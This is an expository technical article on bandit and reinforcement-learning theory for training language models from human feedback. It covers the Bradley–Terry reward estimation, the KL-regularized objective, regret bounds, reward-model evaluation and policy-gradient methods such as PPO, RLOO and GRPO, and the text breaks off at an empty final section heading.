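# Bandit and reinforcement-learning methods for aligning language models with human feedback, and what their guarantees establish

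## Training a language model as a bandit problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A person marks the best of two or more candidate answers to a question, and a training algorithm then makes answers of that kind more likely. Much of the theory treats this as a *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action, receives a noisy signal of how good that action was, and learns nothing about the actions it didn't pick. Theorems about bandit problems describe how much feedback a learner needs and how much reward it loses while learning. These theorems hold under stated assumptions, so their relevance to an actual language model depends largely on how closely its training matches those assumptions.

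A *prompt* x is the text a user sends, and a *response* y is the entire text the model returns. A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The product of these token probabilities is π(y|x), the probability of the full response given the prompt. Mathematically, the model is the distribution π, which is called a *policy* in reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Preference training starts with a *reference policy*, π_ref, and produces a new policy.

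### Bandits and duels

The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes an agent that repeatedly selects one arm from a fixed set and observes random feedback. The agent has to balance *exploration* (trying arms it knows little about) against *exploitation* (pulling the arm that has given the best rewards so far). In a *contextual bandit*, the agent sees a context in each round, takes one action, and observes the reward of that action only. Language-model training has this form, with the prompt as the context and the response as the action.

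Training a language model is an unusual bandit problem because it has so many arms. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* that a twenty-token sentence with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs. The learner tests one output per round, so textbook algorithms that begin by trying every arm once are useless here. Any workable method has to generalize from the responses it has tried to those it has not.

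A *Markov decision process* (MDP), the general model of reinforcement learning, adds consequences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as a tuple (X, Y, P, r, γ): a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(x′|x, y) of reaching state x′ after action y in state x, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. The learner maximizes the discounted sum of rewards over time, so it may pay to take a poor action now in order to reach a good state later. In a contextual bandit the next context does not depend on the last action, and the transition probabilities and the discount drop out. Many RLHF methods make exactly this simplification and treat prompts as independent. For one-shot questions that seems nearly right, since the next user's question rarely hinges on the answer that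 the previous user got. For a conversation it is plainly wrong: a clarifying question changes what the user types next. (One can also treat each token as an action, which turns even a single response into an MDP.)

Human judgments usually come as comparisons, and for these the right model is the *dueling bandit*. In each round the learner picks two actions and learns only which one the judge preferred, with no indication of by how much. To connect comparisons with rewards, nearly everyone assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, under which each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and

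P(y beats y′ given x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. The win rate is one half when the rewards are equal, and it climbs towards 1 as the gap between them grows.

A toy example will make the later definitions easier to check. It has one prompt and three possible responses, y1, y2 and y3. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the less likely a response is, the higher its reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, y2 beats y1, and y3 beats y2, with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The probability that y3 beats y1 is σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so even with the largest reward gap, the worse response wins about one comparison in eight.

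### Where the framing came from

Current methods draw partly on the theory of dueling bandits. Yue, Broder, Kleinberg and Joachims posed the K-armed dueling bandit problem in a 2012 journal article, and Dudík and co-authors added contexts in 2015. Because the learner never sees scores, the 2015 article defines the best policy as the *von Neumann winner*, which wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, always giving the highest-reward response is such a policy. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites both articles when it formally defines language-model alignment as a contextual dueling bandit problem.

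The practical work developed in machine translation. In 2015, Chang and co-authors and Sokolov and co-authors studied what researchers came to call bandit structured prediction, in which the system outputs one translation, receives one score, and is given neither a correct translation nor the score of any alternative. Nguyen and colleagues objected that all such work they knew of assumed the score was exactly what the system should optimize. They simulated more realistic raters by rounding an automatic quality score into a few bins, adding noise and skewing it. They fitted the noise to human ratings of 7,200 sentences, where a translation with an average rating of 50 could easily draw individual ratings from 20 to 80. Their translation systems still improved under this feedback, though no human rated anything during training. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) studied real human feedback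 in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the score. They had contractors compare pairs of clips one to two seconds long, fitted a neural-network reward to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, and trained the policy on that reward with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. People needed to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. These tasks were full MDPs, since a robot's next position depends on its last movement. Language-model training later adopted the idea of using a few thousand human comparisons to train a network that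 then computes the millions of rewards reinforcement learning needs.

### The usual pipeline

OpenAI applied this recipe to a general-purpose language model in InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work in enough detail to serve as the standard case. In the first step, *supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate good answers written by about 40 contractors. The resulting model became the reference policy.

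The contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so there were far more comparisons than prompts, although comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. OpenAI used the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a network of 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. In the last stage, OpenAI trained the language model to score well on the reward model using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in deliberately small steps. This stage used 31,000 further prompts and no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues call the setting a "bandit environment". It presents a random customer prompt, receives a response, returns the reward model's score as the reward, and ends the episode.

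Labelers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But their judgments were noisy, and two training labelers agreed with each other only 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. The toy case is about as noisy. Two people judging independently by its Bradley–Terry probabilities would agree about 79% of the time when comparing y3 with y1, and about 61% of the time on the closer pairs.

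The pipeline contains two bandit problems. In one, people provide the reward, and each observation costs money. In the other, the reward model provides the reward, and observations require only computation. A theorem about "the number of samples needed" to learn from human feedback is normally about the number of human judgments, not how fast PPO increases the reward model's score.

The pipeline also differs from the textbook dueling bandit in when it collects comparisons. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the learner in bandit theory typically chooses each pair after seeing the result of the last, whereas learning from human preferences typically uses a fixed batch of comparisons. InstructGPT was close to the batch setting. Its designers could repeat the labeling and training stages, but most of their comparison data came from the supervised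 models, and only some came from policies already trained with PPO.

### The objective and its exact solution

Maximizing the reward model's score without restraint invites trouble, because the score is only an estimate. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from where it started:

J(π) = average over x of [ E r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ], with y drawn from π(·|x).

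Here E stands for the expected value, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The KL divergence is zero when π and π_ref agree, and it grows large when π often gives responses that π_ref almost never gives. The number β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Liu, Shi and Sun write τ for the same weight, and others use η = 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

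This objective has an exact solution, which a few lines of algebra deliver. Fix a prompt x. Both terms are averages over responses drawn from π, so they combine into one:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Pulling out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ].

The denominator looks like a probability distribution except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) be its sum, and divide by it to define

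π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting this in, the expression becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π = π_β is the unique maximizer. π_β is called the *Gibbs policy*. It reweights each response in the reference policy by the exponential of its reward divided by β. The probabilities it gives the three responses depend heavily on β.

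| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Gibbs policy, β = 1 | Gibbs policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.28 | about 0.00000001 |
| y2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.0001 |
| y3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.9999 |

At β = 1, the best response, y3, is not the most likely one under the Gibbs policy. Always answering y3 would raise the expected reward from the reference policy's 0.5 to 2, but the divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.30 would reduce the net value to −0.30, which is worse than the 0.5 from not training at all. The Gibbs policy has an average reward of 1.06 and a divergence of 0.30, for a net value of 0.77. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always answering y3 is only 0.23, and the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on y3.

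The formula's derivation lets π range over all distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them. Nobody can compute Z(x) directly for a language model either, because the sum runs over every possible text, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. The Gibbs policy is thus a known target that training can only approximate. Any policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_β). In the toy case at β = 1, the untrained reference policy falls short by 0.27.

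### What the guarantees measure

*Regret* is the total value lost over T rounds compared with having used the best policy from the start. If V(π) is the value of a policy and π_t the policy that the learner uses in round t,

Regret(T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [ V(π_best) − V(π_t) ].

In ordinary regret, V is the expected reward and π_best always gives the highest-reward response. In *KL-regularized regret*, V is the penalized objective J and π_best is the Gibbs policy. Each round of a duel shows two responses, so Liu, Chen and colleagues define its regret as the pair's average shortfall, r(x, y_best) − ½ [ r(x, y) + r(x, y′) ]. Showing a judge y1 and y2 gives a regret of 1.5. Showing y3 against itself gives zero regret but no information, so a learner that does not yet know which response is best has to incur some regret to find out.

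Whether bad responses during learning matter depends on who is judging. Liu, Chen and colleagues distinguish a live service, where real users read both responses and every bad one counts, from a project with paid annotators, where a bad response is acceptable if the comparison is informative. InstructGPT's labeling was of the second kind. With paid annotators, the relevant quantity is *sample complexity*, the number of judgments needed to learn a good policy. Formally, it is the smallest n for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ learned from n judgments satisfies V(π_best) − V(π̂) ≤ ε.

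Nearly every bound also contains a term for *coverage*, which describes how well the responses in the data represent those that the target policy would give. One common measure is the largest ratio between the two,

C = max over x and y of π_target(y|x) / π_data(y|x).

Suppose the toy comparisons come from the reference policy. The largest ratio of the Gibbs policy's probability to the reference policy's is 0.34/0.1, or about 3.4, at β = 1 and almost 10 at β = 0.1. A weaker penalty moves the target policy further from the reference policy, which makes it harder for the data to cover. A ratio of 10 is harmless here, since about 18% of randomly drawn pairs compare y3 with a different response. But if the reference policy gave its best answer once in a million tries, 300,000 samples would probably contain no example of it. Liu, Chen and colleagues, drawing on earlier theory by Zhu and co-authors,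 state that RLHF on fixed data has a performance guarantee only if the data adequately cover the optimal policy.

*Realizability* is the assumption that the class of functions the learner is fitting contains the true one, so r ∈ F for a class F of reward functions, or π_best ∈ Π for a class Π of policies. Suppose F contains only functions that rise or fall steadily with a response's length, and y3 is longer than y1 but shorter than y2. Then no function in F can produce the rewards 0, 1 and 2 in the right order, and more data would not help. A large neural network makes the assumption more plausible than a length rule does, but the theorems either assume it holds exactly or include an extra error term.

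Under such assumptions, a typical theorem bounds regret by a constant times √T or a constant times log T. Either bound implies that the learner improves, because a learner that never improved would lose a fixed amount per round and have regret proportional to T. With a √T bound, the average loss per round shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Sampling error in opinion polls shrinks at the same rate. After 100 comparisons of y2 with y1, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 0.044, and reducing that to 0.022 takes 400 comparisons. A log T bound is much stronger. If the constants are 1 and the goal is an average loss of 0.01, √T regret needs 10,000 rounds and log T regret about 650. In terms of sample complexity, the two rates correspond to roughly 1/ε² and 1/ε judgments.

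The constants in these bounds are seldom 1, however. They can depend on the size of the function class, the range of the rewards, β and coverage, so a slow-growing bound with a large constant may be weaker than a faster-growing one at any realistic scale. For example, a bound of 50 log T drops below √T only after about 420,000 rounds, while InstructGPT's comparison data covered 33,000 prompts. The bounds are also upper limits for the worst problem that the assumptions allow, so an algorithm may do far better in practice than its theorem guarantees.

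A log T bound on KL-regularized regret also cannot be compared directly with a √T bound on ordinary regret, because the two measure the distance to different policies. At β = 1, the Gibbs policy for the three responses has zero KL-regularized regret, yet it gives the worst response 28% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.94 below y3's in every round. Whether that shortfall is a real loss depends on what the penalty is for. If staying near the reference policy is valuable in itself, the Gibbs policy is the right one and the shortfall is not a loss. But Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization of an imperfect reward model. On that reading, the 0.94 is reward given up for a safeguard, and KL-regularized regret does not count it.

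## Estimating a reward from pairwise comparisons

The first learning problem in the pipeline is to turn a set of comparisons into a reward function. Each comparison consists of a prompt x, the response y_w that the judge preferred, and the response y_l that lost. *Maximum likelihood* selects the reward function under which the Bradley–Terry model makes the observed outcomes most probable, which is the one that minimizes

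Loss(r) = − Σ_i log σ( r(x_i, y_w,i) − r(x_i, y_l,i) ).

For a single pair of responses, the estimated reward gap is the log of the ratio of one response's wins to the other's. If y2 beats y1 in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimate is log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, close to the true gap of 1 in the toy example. Because there are so many possible responses, the reward function needs a form that generalizes from one response to another.

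### Logistic regression on differences

The simplest such form is linear. A feature map φ turns a prompt and response into d numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). The reward gap is then θ·(φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)), so fitting θ is logistic regression with the feature differences as inputs, as Liu and colleagues point out in their statistical survey. During training, each comparison moves θ along its feature difference with weight 1 − σ(gap), the probability that the current fit gives to the opposite outcome. A comparison where the fit gives the observed outcome a 99% probability gets one-fiftieth the weight of one where it gives 50%.

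The loss contains only differences between rewards, so the data cannot determine their absolute level. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 fit as well as 100, 101 and 102, and the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The constant does not change which policy maximizes the KL-regularized objective, because it cancels in the Gibbs policy. However, a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is not evidence that the first answer is better. The data also cannot determine the weight of a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its language, because the feature's difference is zero in every comparison.

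The data determine the scale of the rewards only because the model fixes the steepness of the logistic function. If judges choose more randomly, the fitted reward gaps between the same responses shrink. The Gibbs policy depends on r/β, so halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty.

The comparisons must also connect the responses to one another. If judges compare y1 with y2 and y2 with y3, the reward gap between y1 and y3 is the sum of the other two gaps. If nobody compares y3 with anything, its reward could be any number, unless the model estimates rewards from features that y3 shares with the other responses.

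### How large the error is

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of this estimator. They assume that the true reward is linear in known features, with parameter θ*. Write Δ_i for the feature difference in comparison i, and average the products of these differences into a matrix:

Σ_D = (1/n) Σ_i Δ_i Δ_iᵀ.

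Then for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate θ̂ satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) + λB² ).

Here ‖v‖_Σ means √(vᵀΣv), C is a universal constant, and B is the greatest length allowed for θ. The small number λ keeps the matrix invertible, and γ depends on how large reward gaps can be. Apart from λ and γ, the error scales as √(d/n), so doubling the number of features doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy.

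The norm on the left is easier to read with λ = 0. Its square is then the average of ((θ̂ − θ*)·Δ_i)² over the dataset, which is the mean squared error of the estimated reward gaps *on the pairs that people compared*. A bound on the ordinary distance between θ̂ and θ* is impossible in general, since θ̂ can be wildly wrong in a direction that the comparisons never tested without any effect on the fit. For a new pair with feature difference u, the error in the estimated gap is at most

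‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ · √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u).

The second factor is small if the data contain many differences resembling u, and large if they contain few.

Suppose the toy dataset has 1,000 comparisons, of which 990 compare y2 with y1 and only 10 compare y3 with y2. The standard error is about 0.07 for the gap between y1 and y2, and about 0.7 for the gap between y2 and y3. The data-weighted error is only about 0.10, because the second gap counts for 1% of the average. In about 1 in 35 such datasets, y3 loses more of its ten comparisons than it wins, so the fit ranks y3, the best response, below y2. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward then chooses the wrong response. Zhu and colleagues propose scoring poorly covered responses pessimistically, an idea from the theory of fixed datasets.

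### Why large reward gaps are hard to measure

In about one such dataset in 23, y3 wins all ten comparisons. The likelihood then keeps rising as the estimated gap grows, and no finite estimate maximizes it. The limit B rules this out, but the underlying difficulty remains in γ, which is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward gap:

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(gap) + e^(−gap)).

Zhu and colleagues set this gap to LB in their pairwise bound, where L is the maximum length of a feature vector. But two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB, which is the value used in their theorem for rankings. Since 2LB is the full range of the rewards, usually written R_max, 1/γ grows like e^(R_max).

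Labels reveal win rates, and the conversion from win rates to rewards divides by the slope. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor in earlier analyses to this step:

error in reward gap ≈ error in win rate / σ′(gap).

When the reward gap is near zero, the slope of the win probability is about 0.25, so an error of one percentage point in the win rate shifts the estimated gap by 0.04. At a gap of 5, the same error shifts it by about 1.5. At a gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. The better response would win all of 1,000 comparisons with probability 0.956 if the gap were 10 and almost 1 if it were 20, so these labels show which response is better but give almost no information about how much better it is.

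Estimating the reward gap between two responses with a standard error of 1 takes about 5 comparisons if the gap is 1 and about 22,000 if it is 10. The bound is even more pessimistic because it contains γ², which makes the number of comparisons it requires grow like e^(2R_max).

The exact size of such a large gap matters when two good responses have each been compared only with a bad one. If their rewards are 8 and 10 above the bad response's, they lose to it about once in 3,000 and once in 22,000 comparisons, so it takes thousands of labels to tell them apart. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough. The factor therefore depends heavily on which pairs people judge, and Chen and colleagues avoid it with an algorithm that selects the pairs.

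Gaps of this size are plausible for questions with one correct answer, where a right response beats a wrong one nearly every time. Even then, judges' mistakes limit how large a gap the fit can recover. If judges click the wrong button 1% of the time, no response wins more than 99% of its comparisons, so the fitted gap for a pair levels off at about log 99 ≈ 4.6.

### Rankings of more than two responses

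InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses at a time. The standard model for such data is *Plackett–Luce*, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge chooses one of K responses as the best, each with probability proportional to its e^r, then repeats this with the remaining responses until all are ranked. With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. In the toy example, the correct ranking y3, y2, y1 has probability 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.49.

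One can fit θ by maximizing the probability of the full rankings. InstructGPT instead split each ranking into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and minimized the pairwise loss, treating each pair as a separate judgment. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimators converge to the true reward. Splitting is valid because each pair within a Plackett–Luce ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model. However, it ignores the dependence between pairs, and the full-ranking fit has smaller variance when there is a lot of data. Their finite-sample error bound is nevertheless larger for the full-ranking fit, with an additional factor of K⁴ under the square root, which they attribute to a loose analysis.

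In both bounds, n is the number of rankings. A ranking of nine responses therefore counts as one sample, not 36, although Σ_D averages over all 36 pairs and may cover more directions. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that rankings also help when annotators belong to hidden groups with different tastes, because identifying the groups requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise comparisons.

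### From the linear model to a neural network

In practice, a language model supplies the features. Developers take a pretrained transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), remove the layer that predicts the next token, and attach a *scalar head*, which maps the network's internal representation of the text to one number. Liu and colleagues report that this representation has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. Training then adjusts the entire network, so the features change too. The linear theorem covers only the simpler case in which the features stay frozen.

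Even in that case, the bound is too weak to certify a real reward model. With 4,096 features and InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings, √(d/n) is about 0.35. If rewards span a range of only 4, dividing by γ raises this to about 20, so the bound guarantees a typical error below 20C. Since the gaps cannot exceed 4, that guarantee is uninformative unless C is far below 1. The bound is more useful for showing how the error depends on the number of features, the coverage of the data and the range of the rewards.

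Developers therefore rely on tests of reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. In most categories, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. The best model they tested scored 84.1%, against 25% for guessing. They also trained their own reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss and found that the starting network mattered greatly. On mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama 3.1.

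Reward models of this kind are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a ready-made 8-billion-parameter reward model in reinforcement learning to improve answers that no program can check. The main alternative is a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes its verdict as text, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models outperform generative ones at 7 or 8 billion parameters but gain little when scaled to 70 billion, while generative models improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

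### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Developers usually measure a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. How well this accuracy predicts the final result depends on how they use the reward model's scores. Malik and colleagues first tried *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several answers (here 16) and the reward model selects one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

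They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, and the relationship largely disappeared. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse, because they started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy or were trained on different prompts.

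This is partly because best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, whereas training also uses their size. Scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 rank the three toy responses perfectly, but at β = 1 the Gibbs policy gives them probabilities of 0.597, 0.301 and 0.102, almost the same as the starting policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a reward model by shrinking the gaps between true rewards while preserving their order. It was 100% accurate, but the policy improved much more slowly with it than with reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own responses correctly.

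A reward model's accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test, just as the error bound depends on which pairs are in the data. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons. The one trained only on pairs from an existing dataset ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs of the policy's own responses. The one trained only on the policy's responses scored 63% and 66%. Reward models that did well on the dataset but poorly on the policy's responses worked poorly for training the policy, and standard benchmarks measure accuracy on existing datasets.

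Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. One reason is that misjudging a response the policy almost never gives has little effect, and some errors even help. In a small simulation, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the best response was rare at the start, the policy first settled on the mediocre one and stalled. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response −1 prevented this. Shang and colleagues also devised a measure of accuracy that ignores some harmless errors. It usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement also remained below 0.4. Both this study and that of Razin and colleagues used another reward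 model in place of the true reward, so "accuracy" means agreement with that model and not with people.

Other benchmarks give similarly weak correlations. *R-Align* (2026) finds correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between the accuracy of generative reward models and the quality of the policies they train. The correlation rises to between 0.92 and 0.96 when the score also checks the reasoning behind each verdict, although the comparison includes models that *R-Align* proposes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models predict individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results and 0.26 with best-of-N results, so the correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found does not hold for every task.

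A more accurate judge can even lead to a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares generative judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately, on creative writing. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs of stories at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained on the immediate judges' verdicts reached the higher peak quality. The strength of the judge still mattered, since larger immediate judges led to better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. But the two kinds of judge also differed in their training method, so reasoning may not be the cause of the reversal. The policies were also rated by a 32-billion-parameter model rather than by people. That model answers immediately too and may share errors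 with the immediate judges, and a limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

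## Optimizing the policy with policy gradients

Once there is a reward model, the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters θ to make high-scoring responses more likely. It can't score every possible response, so it samples a few, scores them and changes θ accordingly. *Policy gradient* methods do this by estimating the gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction in which a small change in θ raises the expected reward fastest.

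### The gradient and its baseline

For one prompt, the expected reward is J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y). Only the policy depends on θ, and ∇π = π ∇log π, so

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ].

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it from sampled responses. This estimate is the REINFORCE estimator, which Williams published in 1992. A gradient step using it moves θ towards making each sampled response more likely, in proportion to its reward.

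Subtracting a constant b from every reward leaves the average unchanged, because

E[ b ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] = b Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0.

The constant b, called the *baseline*, can be any number that does not depend on the sampled response. A good choice is close to the policy's expected reward, so that r − b estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better a response is than the policy's average.

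The toy example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose each response has one adjustable number, its *logit*, and the policy is the *softmax* of the logits, so that π(y) is proportional to e^(θ_y). The derivative of the expected reward with respect to θ_y is then π(y)(r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward, here 0.5. This gives −0.30 for y1 and +0.15 each for y2 and y3. An estimate of y1's derivative from one sampled response has a standard deviation of 0.40 with no baseline and 0.20 with b = 0.5. If the reward model instead scores the responses 100, 101 and 102, which fits the same comparisons equally well, the standard deviation without a baseline rises to 49. Matching the precision obtained with b = 0.5 would then take about 58,000 times as many samples. With b = 100.5, the standard deviation is still 0.20.

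Replacing r with R = r − β log(π_θ/π_ref) in the same formula gives the gradient of the KL-penalized objective, because the extra term from differentiating log π_θ averages to zero.

### Leave-one-out baselines

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue for using this simple estimator on language models, with a baseline that Kool and co-authors proposed in 2019. The algorithm, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples k responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

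A_i = R_i − (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j.

It then multiplies each A_i by ∇log π_θ(y_i|x) and averages the k results. Leaving response i out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the estimate stays unbiased.

Suppose four answers to a math question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and each answer's baseline is the mean reward of the other three. The right answer has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1. Each wrong answer has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. Subtracting the mean of all four rewards instead would give advantages of 3/4 and −1/4. With k answers, this change multiplies every advantage by (k−1)/k, so the direction of the update stays the same.

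### PPO's clip and value function

RLOO treats the whole response as one action. PPO, the algorithm that trained InstructGPT, treats each token as an action, and it makes several updates from the same batch of samples. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch. PPO therefore weights each token by the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability under the sampling policy, and maximizes

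min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A ),

where clip(·) restricts ρ to the given interval. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage adds to the objective until its probability reaches 0.12. Beyond that the objective is flat, and the token's gradient is zero. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability falls to 0.08. The minimum keeps the gradient alive when a probability has moved in the wrong direction, so later updates can still correct it.

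*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested this rule on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because training on one task ended far worse than the random policy.

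PPO gets its baseline from a *value function*, a second network that takes the prompt and the response so far and predicts the final reward. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how much the advantage relies on these predictions. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the actual final reward minus the predicted one. At lower values, later predictions partly replace the actual reward, which reduces variance but adds bias when the predictions are wrong. The value function also increases memory use, since PPO may need to hold four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function.

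Ahmadian and colleagues argue that language models need little of PPO's clipping and variance reduction. A pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its gradient estimates are less noisy than those of a robot policy that starts from random parameters. In their PPO runs, clipping was active less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly improved performance. Reward was highest when the advantage estimator's λ was 1, the setting with the least bias and the most variance.

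They also compared complete algorithms, with GPT-4 as the judge. On summarization, RLOO with four samples beat the reference summaries 77.9% of the time, while PPO beat them 67.6% of the time. In dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 64.1% for RLOO and 32.0% for PPO. The dialogue gap may overstate PPO's weakness. PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO, which suggests the PPO run was badly tuned.

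### GRPO

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also replaces the value network with a group of samples. The network is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because only the last token receives a reward. GRPO instead samples G responses per prompt and gives every token of response i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

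For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio, averages over the tokens of each response, and subtracts a KL penalty from the objective separately from the advantages.

DeepSeek used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers per question and a KL weight of 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek made only one update per batch, so ρ was 1 at each update and the clip had no effect.

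### When a checker replaces the judge

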